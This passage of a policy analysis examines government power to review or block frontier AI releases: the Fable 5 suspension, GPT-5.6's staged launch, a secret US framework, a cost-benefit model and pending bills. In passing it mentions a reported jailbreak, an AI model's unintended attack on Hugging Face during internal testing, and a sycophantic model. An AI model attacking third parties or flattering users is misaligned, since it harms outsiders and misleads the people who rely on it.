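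The suspension also matters to companies that build on such models. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on a Friday evening without notice, and their own risk assessments would not have prevented this. Anthropic's other models kept working. A pharmacy should therefore choose a second model in advance and run the same tests on it, since a hurried switch could bring back failures it had already fixed.

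### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government its plans and GPT-5.6's abilities before launching the model. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released only a preview to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had intended to release the model to everyone that day.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government vetted them, and Wingrove and Metz write that the government approved them. In its own statement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

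On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, *Axios* reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Neither side has published what the government tested in that time, what it found or whether OpenAI changed anything. No law required OpenAI to wait, but the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market, so OpenAI had more reason to comply with the request than it would have had a month earlier.

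This delay harmed customers far less than the one before it, because nobody had yet built a product on GPT-5.6, while Fable 5's users lost something they already relied on. Government intervention does less harm before a launch than after it.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The June order gave officials about two months to write the framework for voluntary reviews, and the White House said they met the deadline. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official confirmed this but did not reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Staff briefed selected companies on 4 August. According to Semafor, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way.

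The White House didn't plan to publish its AI framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the framework was expected to set the rules for the 30-day access, including those on confidentiality, protection against rogue insiders and ownership of intellectual property. The benchmarks are classified under the order. It was unclear who could become a trusted partner, or whether an allied government would qualify.

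The US government has good reason to keep its test questions secret. A published cyberattack benchmark would help developers train their models to do well on it, and it might show attackers which abilities the NSA worries about. This reason doesn't apply to the procedure. China publishes its sample sizes and pass marks without the questions, and the US government could similarly state how it chooses trusted partners, how long a review takes and how a developer can contest the result.

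Critics with very different politics have objected to the framework's secrecy. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complains that the public will not learn the criteria, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A small company that has never seen the rules can't easily judge whether they will cover its next model, which gives an advantage to the large companies that saw the preview.

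The administration has also restricted information about test results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while the order was being implemented.

The framework also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A policy adviser quoted in the article argues that a voluntary arrangement with American developers was never going to work for Chinese ones. That is true, but it means the review covers models a company can withdraw and omits those whose weights nobody can recall. On grounds of reversibility, the review should give open models priority.

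The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covered. The September accord between the White House and six companies added promises about audits and internal controls, but it didn't settle how the government decides on a release.

### Whether American developers now need approval

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has in effect created a licensing system. It says the government punished one company, slowed another by request, and then wrote secret rules that nobody will feel free to ignore. Adam Conner, who raised the open questions in October, also wrote this piece, so the two count as one critic's view. Others reached a similar view independently. The Next Web calls the combination of classified benchmarks, undisclosed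 thresholds and a 30-day preview a de facto gate, and Stratfor used the word "licensing" in the title of its piece.

President Trump's executive order on government review of AI models explicitly creates no licensing requirement, and a developer that releases a model without showing it to the government breaks no known rule. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests, however, that participation may become an industry norm.

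In practice, whether a developer needs government approval before releasing a model depends on the developer. A large American company with a model that is good at hacking would be reckless to release it without telling the government first, because officials have shown that they can remove such a model within hours. The company would probably also delay the release if officials asked. For a handful of companies, this is close to prior approval. There is no sign that the government expects requests for approval from smaller developers, companies that publish model weights, or businesses that offer a chatbot, such as a pharmacy.

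The evidence is still limited. The two interventions that became public both began in June, before the framework existed, and secrecy makes it impossible to count the requests that companies have quietly accepted since. GPT-6 Astra went on general release in September despite its Critical rating for cyberattacks, so the government evidently doesn't stop every dangerous model.

### Known criteria and official discretion

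The cases differ in what the company could have found out before it launched.

| Case | Legal basis | Evidence | Length of delay | What ended it | Could the company know the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: filing | Interim Measures of 2023 | Security assessment and the regulator's review | About two months on average in Beijing | An accepted filing | Largely, though some categories are vague |
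| Italy: ChatGPT | GDPR, temporary limit on data use | A data leak, poor notices, no age check | Four weeks | New notices, an objection form, an age question | The duties, but not how they applied to chatbots |
| Ireland: Bard | GDPR supervision, no formal ban | No impact assessment supplied | One month | More information and controls for users | Yes |
| Ireland: Meta AI | GDPR supervision, no formal ban | Concerns about training on users' posts | Nine months | A limited launch without that training | Partly |
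| US: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls | A reported jailbreak, not published | 18 days | Security commitments and new classifiers | No |
| US: GPT-5.6 | None; a request | Not published | About 12 days | The government's consent | No |

Only China routinely requires models to be assessed against published pass marks before launch. Chinese officials still have a good deal of discretion, because they can interpret "harming the national image" however they want, and a company that fails is unlikely to win an argument about it. Published criteria make decisions predictable without making them fair. They may also measure the wrong thing, since a model could pass China's test and still help someone attack a power station.

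Ireland's delay of Bard was the case most closely tied to a prior assessment. The law required a particular document, the regulator asked to see it, and the launch went ahead once Google had answered. The regulator only had to notice that Google hadn't yet provided the document, which an office with few technical staff can do. It didn't have to prove that Bard was dangerous.

The American interventions relied most on discretion. Anthropic had assessed Fable 5 extensively, with the government's own testers taking part, but the assessment made no difference to the outcome because nobody had agreed beforehand what result would be good enough. The American interventions were also the fastest. If Fable 5 really had been giving strangers the means to attack hospitals, the Italian and American methods could have stopped it within a day, while the AI Act's structured dialogue might have taken weeks.

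## Whether regulators should be able to block a release

A law can let a regulator stop a release in two ways. It can require the developer to wait for the regulator's consent, which is prior approval, or it can let the developer go ahead unless the regulator objects in time, which is a blocking power. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow, because an unanswered application keeps a model off the market under prior approval but not under a blocking power.

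Members of the US Congress proposed versions of both in 2026, and none is law. The proposals concern a small number of very advanced models, so a pharmacy wouldn't need anyone's consent to launch its chatbot, though it could lose the model the chatbot runs on. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, but the federal government later came to fear the effects of overregulation on AI development.

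### Arguments for the power

Much of the risk falls on people who never chose to take it. A customer who distrusts the pharmacy's chatbot can phone a pharmacist instead, but Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A developer that loses sales by waiting and pays for only part of the damage a release causes will tend to release too early, even if its staff mean well.

On 16 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders. They asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards set by the government, and for compulsory independent evaluations before a company uses a model internally or releases it. The letter doesn't mention licences, but a binding standard would have little effect if a company could release a model that failed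 it.

Opponents can reply that courts will make a company pay for the harm it causes. This is a good answer for a break-in that costs $5 million but a poor one for an attack that kills ten thousand people, especially if nobody can trace the attack to a particular model.

A court also acts too late if the developer has already published the weights. This argument applies to fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest, because a company can withdraw a model it hosts itself, as Anthropic did within hours in June. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it.

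Supporters also doubt that a company can judge its own product fairly when a launch is worth billions. Representative Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026): "No industry gets to police itself." In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compares AI to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. Amodei counters that a company can benefit from being careful. But Anthropic also argues that if it paused alone, careless rivals would set the pace, and that is a reason for a rule that binds all of them at once.

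Both sides cite the companies' record, including Anthropic's withholding of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's release of Astra. A power to block releases matters only when a company won't withhold a model voluntarily, and the record is too short to show how often that would happen.

### Arguments against it

The most obvious objection to blocking releases is that it keeps safe models from people who would benefit from them. The US government's delays have so far lasted less than three weeks each, shorter than the one Anthropic chose for itself in November. A permanent system could be slower. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an approval rule would have real force only if the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.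 An agency without them would have to delay every developer or approve models without testing them properly.

Others doubt that anyone can tell which models to block. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, as saying that AI is "hard to measure" and moves too fast for the law. He wants a competitive market of independent verifiers instead of fixed rules. The tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that AI is indeed hard to measure, but a private verifier has to use the same imperfect tests as a government one. Imperfect tests also make a developer's own clean result less trustworthy.

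Foreign competition worries people in both parties, and President Trump gave it as his reason for postponing his executive order in May. Even if the federal government blocks an American model, it can't recall a Chinese one whose weights are already on thousands of computers. This weakens the case for blocking a release to the extent that the harm would happen anyway, which the calculation below includes. A delay can also give defenders time to repair their software before a foreign model catches up.

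Approval could favour large companies too. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was promoting rules that would hurt start-ups. The worry is reasonable, because a review that costs $5 million is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. But few small companies can afford a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold at that level would exempt nearly all of them until computing becomes much cheaper. Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked a year later, would also make it hard to block a model, and a company hoping to use licences against start-ups would have written a stricter one.

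The industry group NetChoice has a narrower complaint, fearing that compulsory audits would put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Drug regulators have handled trade secrets for decades, so this is a reason for strict security at the regulator rather than for having no audits.

Political misuse is harder to answer. Officials could block a release by a company they dislike, or merely let the company know that they might. The Center for American Progress notes that before agreeing to limit GPT-5.6, OpenAI had twice seen the government act against Anthropic, once over the terms of a contract for classified systems and once through export controls. Testers may also come under pressure. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at a federal AI safety centre, supposedly an independent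 division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office.

The best reply is that the government intervened twice in June without any law on reviewing models, so declining to write one doesn't stop officials from misusing the powers they already have. A statute with published criteria and a quick appeal would leave them less room to do so, provided it also kept them from using export controls to get around it. But no statute can make officials impartial, and supporters of prior approval tend not to discuss this.

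The free-speech objection applies mainly in the United States. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argues that the First Amendment protects what people express with AI. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require government approval before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could review films in advance only if the censor had to prove its case, act within a short fixed period and get a prompt decision from a judge. China's filing system shows how easily a safety review can become censorship.

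A rule limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would stand a better chance in court, because it would concern what a model can do, not the opinions it expresses. The free-speech objection is strongest for published weights, because releasing them is most like publishing a text, but this is also the one kind of release that nobody can reverse.

### What the comparison with medicines supports

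People who favour prior approval usually point to medicines. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company normally tests it in animals, notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and then runs trials in three phases, starting with a few dozen people and often ending with several thousand. The company must show that the drug is safe and works. For a standard application, the FDA aims to decide about ten months after accepting the file. After approval, it continues to watch for side effects and can withdraw the drug.

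The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed in *Safe before sale* (2023) that regulators apply lessons from this system to the large models that other products depend on. Its proposals include approval gates, at which the developer must supply evidence before continuing, and continued oversight after release.

The comparison holds for the problem of getting evidence. A patient can't tell by looking at a pill whether it damages the liver, and the manufacturer has little reason to pay for a trial that might show it does, so the FDA requires the company to run one. AI developers are in a similar position, because they have most of the evidence about their models and decide which tests to pay for.

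Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use "approval regulation" for rules that make a licence depend on a minimum of experiments. They think a simple version would suit advanced AI badly, for four reasons:

- **The product is hard to define.** A drug's molecule stays the same, whereas a developer may update a model every month and connect it to new tools.
- **Nobody knows the full range of harms.** A trial can count heart attacks, but nobody could have designed one to count a kind of failure that no one had thought of.
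- **The harm may spread.** A bad drug mostly hurts those who take it. A model can be used against people who have never heard of it.
- **Many companies share the work.** The FDA can hold one manufacturer to account, but a chatbot's behaviour depends on the developer, the deployer and anyone who fine-tunes the model.

The spread of harm makes a trial less informative, but it also strengthens the case for a regulator, since the victims can't protect themselves by refusing the product. The difficulty of defining the product is a reason to approve a specific version with specific safeguards, and to review it again after a major change. Carpenter and Ezell themselves expect better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to reduce some of these problems.

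Even drug trials miss rare harms. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure is still compatible with a rate of one in a thousand, by the rule of three. The FDA can accept this because doctors report side effects and the agency can take the drug off the market, but a regulator couldn't recall a model's weights once they were published.

The FDA's most famous success came before the law required its explicit approval for new drugs. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, could restart the clock by rejecting the application as incomplete, without having to prove that the drug was dangerous. She kept doing so until doctors in Europe discovered the damage. Congress began requiring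 explicit approval, and proof that drugs work, in 1962.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had greatly reduced the number of new drugs without keeping enough bad ones off the market to make up for it. Other researchers have disputed how much of the decline the law caused. Still, patients who die because a drug was delayed are much harder to count than those killed by a bad one. A regulator blamed only for the second group will be too cautious, and an AI regulator would face the same bias.

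### When a block is worth its cost

Let *H* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model, *D* the cost of delaying a safe one, and *p* the probability that a model is dangerous. On average, releasing it costs *pH* and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*D*. Blocking is cheaper when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as *p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*).

If the harm from releasing an unsafe model is 50 times the loss from delaying a safe one, a regulator should block any model whose probability of being unsafe exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. That includes a model that is 97% likely to be safe.

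A test changes *p*. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 40 | 10 |
| Safe models | 95 | 855 |
| Share that is dangerous | About 30% | About 1.2% |

The regulator should block the flagged models and allow the release of the others, because 30% of flagged models are unsafe, far above the 2% threshold for blocking, and only 1.2% of unflagged models are. A critic could say the test is useless because seven out of ten flagged models are safe, but it still identifies which models exceed the regulator's threshold for risk.

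The verdict changes with *H* and *D*. This table gives the total cost for the same 1,000 models, in multiples of *D*:

| Harm of a dangerous release | Release everything | Block flagged models | Block everything | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = 2*D* | 100 | 115 | 950 | Release everything |
| *H* = 10*D* | 500 | 195 | 950 | Block flagged models |
| *H* = 50*D* | 2,500 | 595 | 950 | Block flagged models |
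| *H* = 200*D* | 10,000 | 2,095 | 950 | Block everything |

Following the test is best when *H* is between about 2.4 and 85.5 times *D*. Below that range, a flag isn't worth acting on, and above it, even a cleared model is too risky to release. People who want to stop building the most powerful systems altogether hold roughly the second view. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants a ban on superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). If a better test caught 95% of dangerous models with the same false alarms, the total loss from following it would be 595*D* even at *H* = 200*D*, and the regulator could again allow most models to be released.

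Much of the political argument is therefore about the size of the possible harm, *H*. Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether regulators should be able to block a release, because one imagines an expensive hack and the other imagines a pandemic.

The formula also assumes that a block prevents all the harm. If a foreign model would cause half of it anyway, a block prevents only 25*D* of the 50*D*, and the threshold rises from 2% to nearly 4%. A flagged model would still be far above it. In this example, blocking flagged models stops being worthwhile only when about 95% of the harm would happen anyway. Foreign competition can also raise *D*, if a delay makes a country lose its lead, so it weakens the case for blocking but doesn't by itself rule it out.

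The share of dangerous models matters more. If it were one in a thousand instead of one in twenty, fewer than 1% of flagged models would be dangerous, and at *H* = 50*D* the regulator should ignore the flag. This is a good reason to limit a blocking power to the most advanced models. If the same test were applied to every company's chatbot, it would stop about a hundred safe products for each dangerous one.

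Nobody knows the true values of *H* and *D*, or whether the 5% is accurate. But a regulator can reduce *D* by deciding quickly, whereas it has little influence over *H* once a model has been released.

### The proposals in Congress

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, there were three serious bills on advanced AI by early December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senate leaders had been negotiating another bill, and Anthropic had circulated its own draft.

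| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | Senate talks | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Representative Lori Trahan | Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Anthropic |
| Stage | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft | Revised bill | Terms reported in September | Leaked in October |
| Models covered | Advanced models | Frontier models | Frontier models | Those with the most advanced capabilities | Frontier models |
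| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | In dispute | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| When the government can stop a model | Always, until it approves | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous | If the model is dangerous, though no federal safety standard is binding | If it judges the model unsafe | If there is an imminent risk of very large harm |
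| Who decides | The regulator | The Commerce Secretary | The government | The government, but the company can go to court | A federal court |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain | Overridden | Those on frontier AI overridden |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval, because a developer would need consent before each release. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That would be an improvement in one respect, since the present arrangement has no public rules.

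The SAFE AI Act goes further in other ways. Its evaluators would test models before companies use them internally as well as before release, and models would have to meet government standards. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a sponsor from each party.

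The bill's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, which would be September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be able to improve itself without human help in 2027. Even if that happened a year later than he thinks, the rules would arrive late. The government could shorten the wait by starting with the few developers that already work with outside assessors.

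Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill on 23 July 2026, with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Private verifiers would report to CAISI at least twice a year, and if a verifier found a model too dangerous, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to intervene, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the plan. Obernolte had not formally joined a revised version of the bill by 4 December.

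In *Check Before Launch*, the centrist think tank Third Way considers both private and government testers workable. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. That seems right, because competition between verifiers is of little use with so few customers, and Gujarat's factories showed the risk of letting customers choose their auditors. The best argument for private testers is the White House's reported contact with federal testers.

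The Senate talks centered on a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models.

Anthropic's draft would give the government the narrowest power. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Companies could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator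 that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its evaluation.

The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court. According to Hashim, the judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would hurt the developer, its users and the public (*D* in the formula). Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available (*H*). Evaluators could also certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for what counts as safe.

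Hashim attributes the draft to how the government treated Anthropic. A company in that position has good reason to want a judge involved. But the draft protects Anthropic from a bad order much better than it protects the public from a bad release, and it fits poorly with Amodei's call for a law against deploying models before their safeguards are ready. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

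An older Senate bill is stricter than most of these. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring advanced AI systems from interstate or foreign commerce until they met safety criteria, with the Department of Energy in charge of testing, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The programme would start within 90 days of enactment, and fines would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. For a company with $800 million in annual revenue, a year of fines at that minimum would equal almost half its revenue. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a year later the two senators were pressing the leadership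 for a vote on their AI bill.

Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control Congress, so the Democratic proposals may be more likely to pass than they were in 2026, although President Trump could still veto them.

### Liability, insurance, recall and emergency orders

Liability has one large advantage over any form of approval: nobody has to predict the harm, because a court looks at what happened. In its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, California asks for an injunction as well as penalties, so the case could change how the company runs its internal tests. A rule about releases wouldn't cover those tests. But the state sued four months after the attack, and a judgment may take years.

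Liability also works only up to what a company can pay. If a disaster would cost $500 billion and the company is worth $50 billion, it can lose at most a tenth of that, so it will take risks it wouldn't take if it had to cover the full amount. Victims also need a legal rule that covers their case. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which describes the Hugging Face attack quite well. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm would give a developer's other duties consequences, but that turning the principle into a workable standard is the hardest part.

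Compulsory insurance would put a price on the risk before release. In the invented example used earlier, a model caused 0.02 serious incidents a year under general access and 0.002 under vetted access. If each incident cost $10 billion, the expected losses would be $200 million and $20 million a year, so a developer whose premium reflected them could save about $180 million a year by vetting its customers. But insurers would also be guessing, because they have no record of such disasters, and an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten is a poor basis for a premium. Insurers also limit what they will pay. For nuclear power, American law addresses this limit by combining private insurance with a common fund to which all reactor operators contribute, and AI developers could have a similar arrangement.

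Recall after release is the European approach for the most advanced models. It suits products that the developer hosts and whose faults appear gradually, such as the sycophantic version of GPT‑4o. It doesn't help when the weights have been published or when the harm is done before anyone notices.

An emergency stop order works much faster. On 23 July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, members of both parties introduced a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The government could also restrict a system without shutting it down (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senator John Kennedy planned a similar bill in September, though Stanciuc reports that senators didn't expect it to advance.

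Stop orders can cover unreleased models without delaying safe ones. But the government can use them only if it knows about the danger. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a stop order could have prevented it only if someone had told the government in time. The power to issue stop orders therefore needs a duty to report near misses. It also needs published criteria, or it will work much like the June directive against Anthropic.

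None of the four alternatives works well for an irreversible release by a company that can't pay for the damage, so someone has to be able to block such a release beforehand. Liability and recall are probably enough for most other products.

### What a blocking power has to settle

**Burden of proof.** How strong the proof must be can matter more than which side has to provide it, which is what lawyers usually ask. If a flagged model has a 30% chance of being dangerous and the law requires proof above 50%, a government that must prove danger will fail and a developer that must prove safety will succeed, so the model is released either way. When releasing a dangerous model would do 50 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the developer should have to show that its model is about 98% likely to be safe. No court will calculate so precisely, but a law could require "high confidence" for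 severe harms and a lower standard for smaller ones.

The regulator should publish its criteria so that developers know before training which abilities will trigger a review and how well their safeguards must then perform. It can still keep the test questions secret. The criteria should also cover jailbreaks, since Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about whether a narrow jailbreak justified a recall.

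The law should set a deadline for the regulator's decision and a default outcome if the regulator misses it. If the agency is understaffed, automatic approval will let dangerous models through, and automatic refusal will hold up safe ones. The default should depend on whether the developer can reverse the release. Developers could be allowed to release a hosted model after, say, 30 days without a decision, but they should need approval before publishing a model's weights.

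**Appeal.** An Italian court annulled the fine against OpenAI 15 months after the regulator imposed it. A blocked model can be obsolete after that long. A law that lets regulators block releases should guarantee a first hearing within days, before judges who have their own technical advisers. The judges should weigh both the harm of wrongly releasing the model and the harm of wrongly blocking it. The block should normally stay in force until they decide, because it is easier to compensate a company for lost sales than to undo an attack.

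**Internal use.** A power that begins at release would not have covered either incident of July 2026. But internal use has no launch date, because engineers start running a model while it is still in training. The law could instead require a review before particular steps, such as giving a model internet access with reduced safeguards or letting it do most of the work on its successor.

Sometimes a model will still be too dangerous to release after the developer has tried every safeguard. The law has to specify whether the developer may keep using the model internally, who guards the weights against theft, and when the developer can apply again. Without such rules, a developer could obey an order not to release a model and still use it to build a more capable one.
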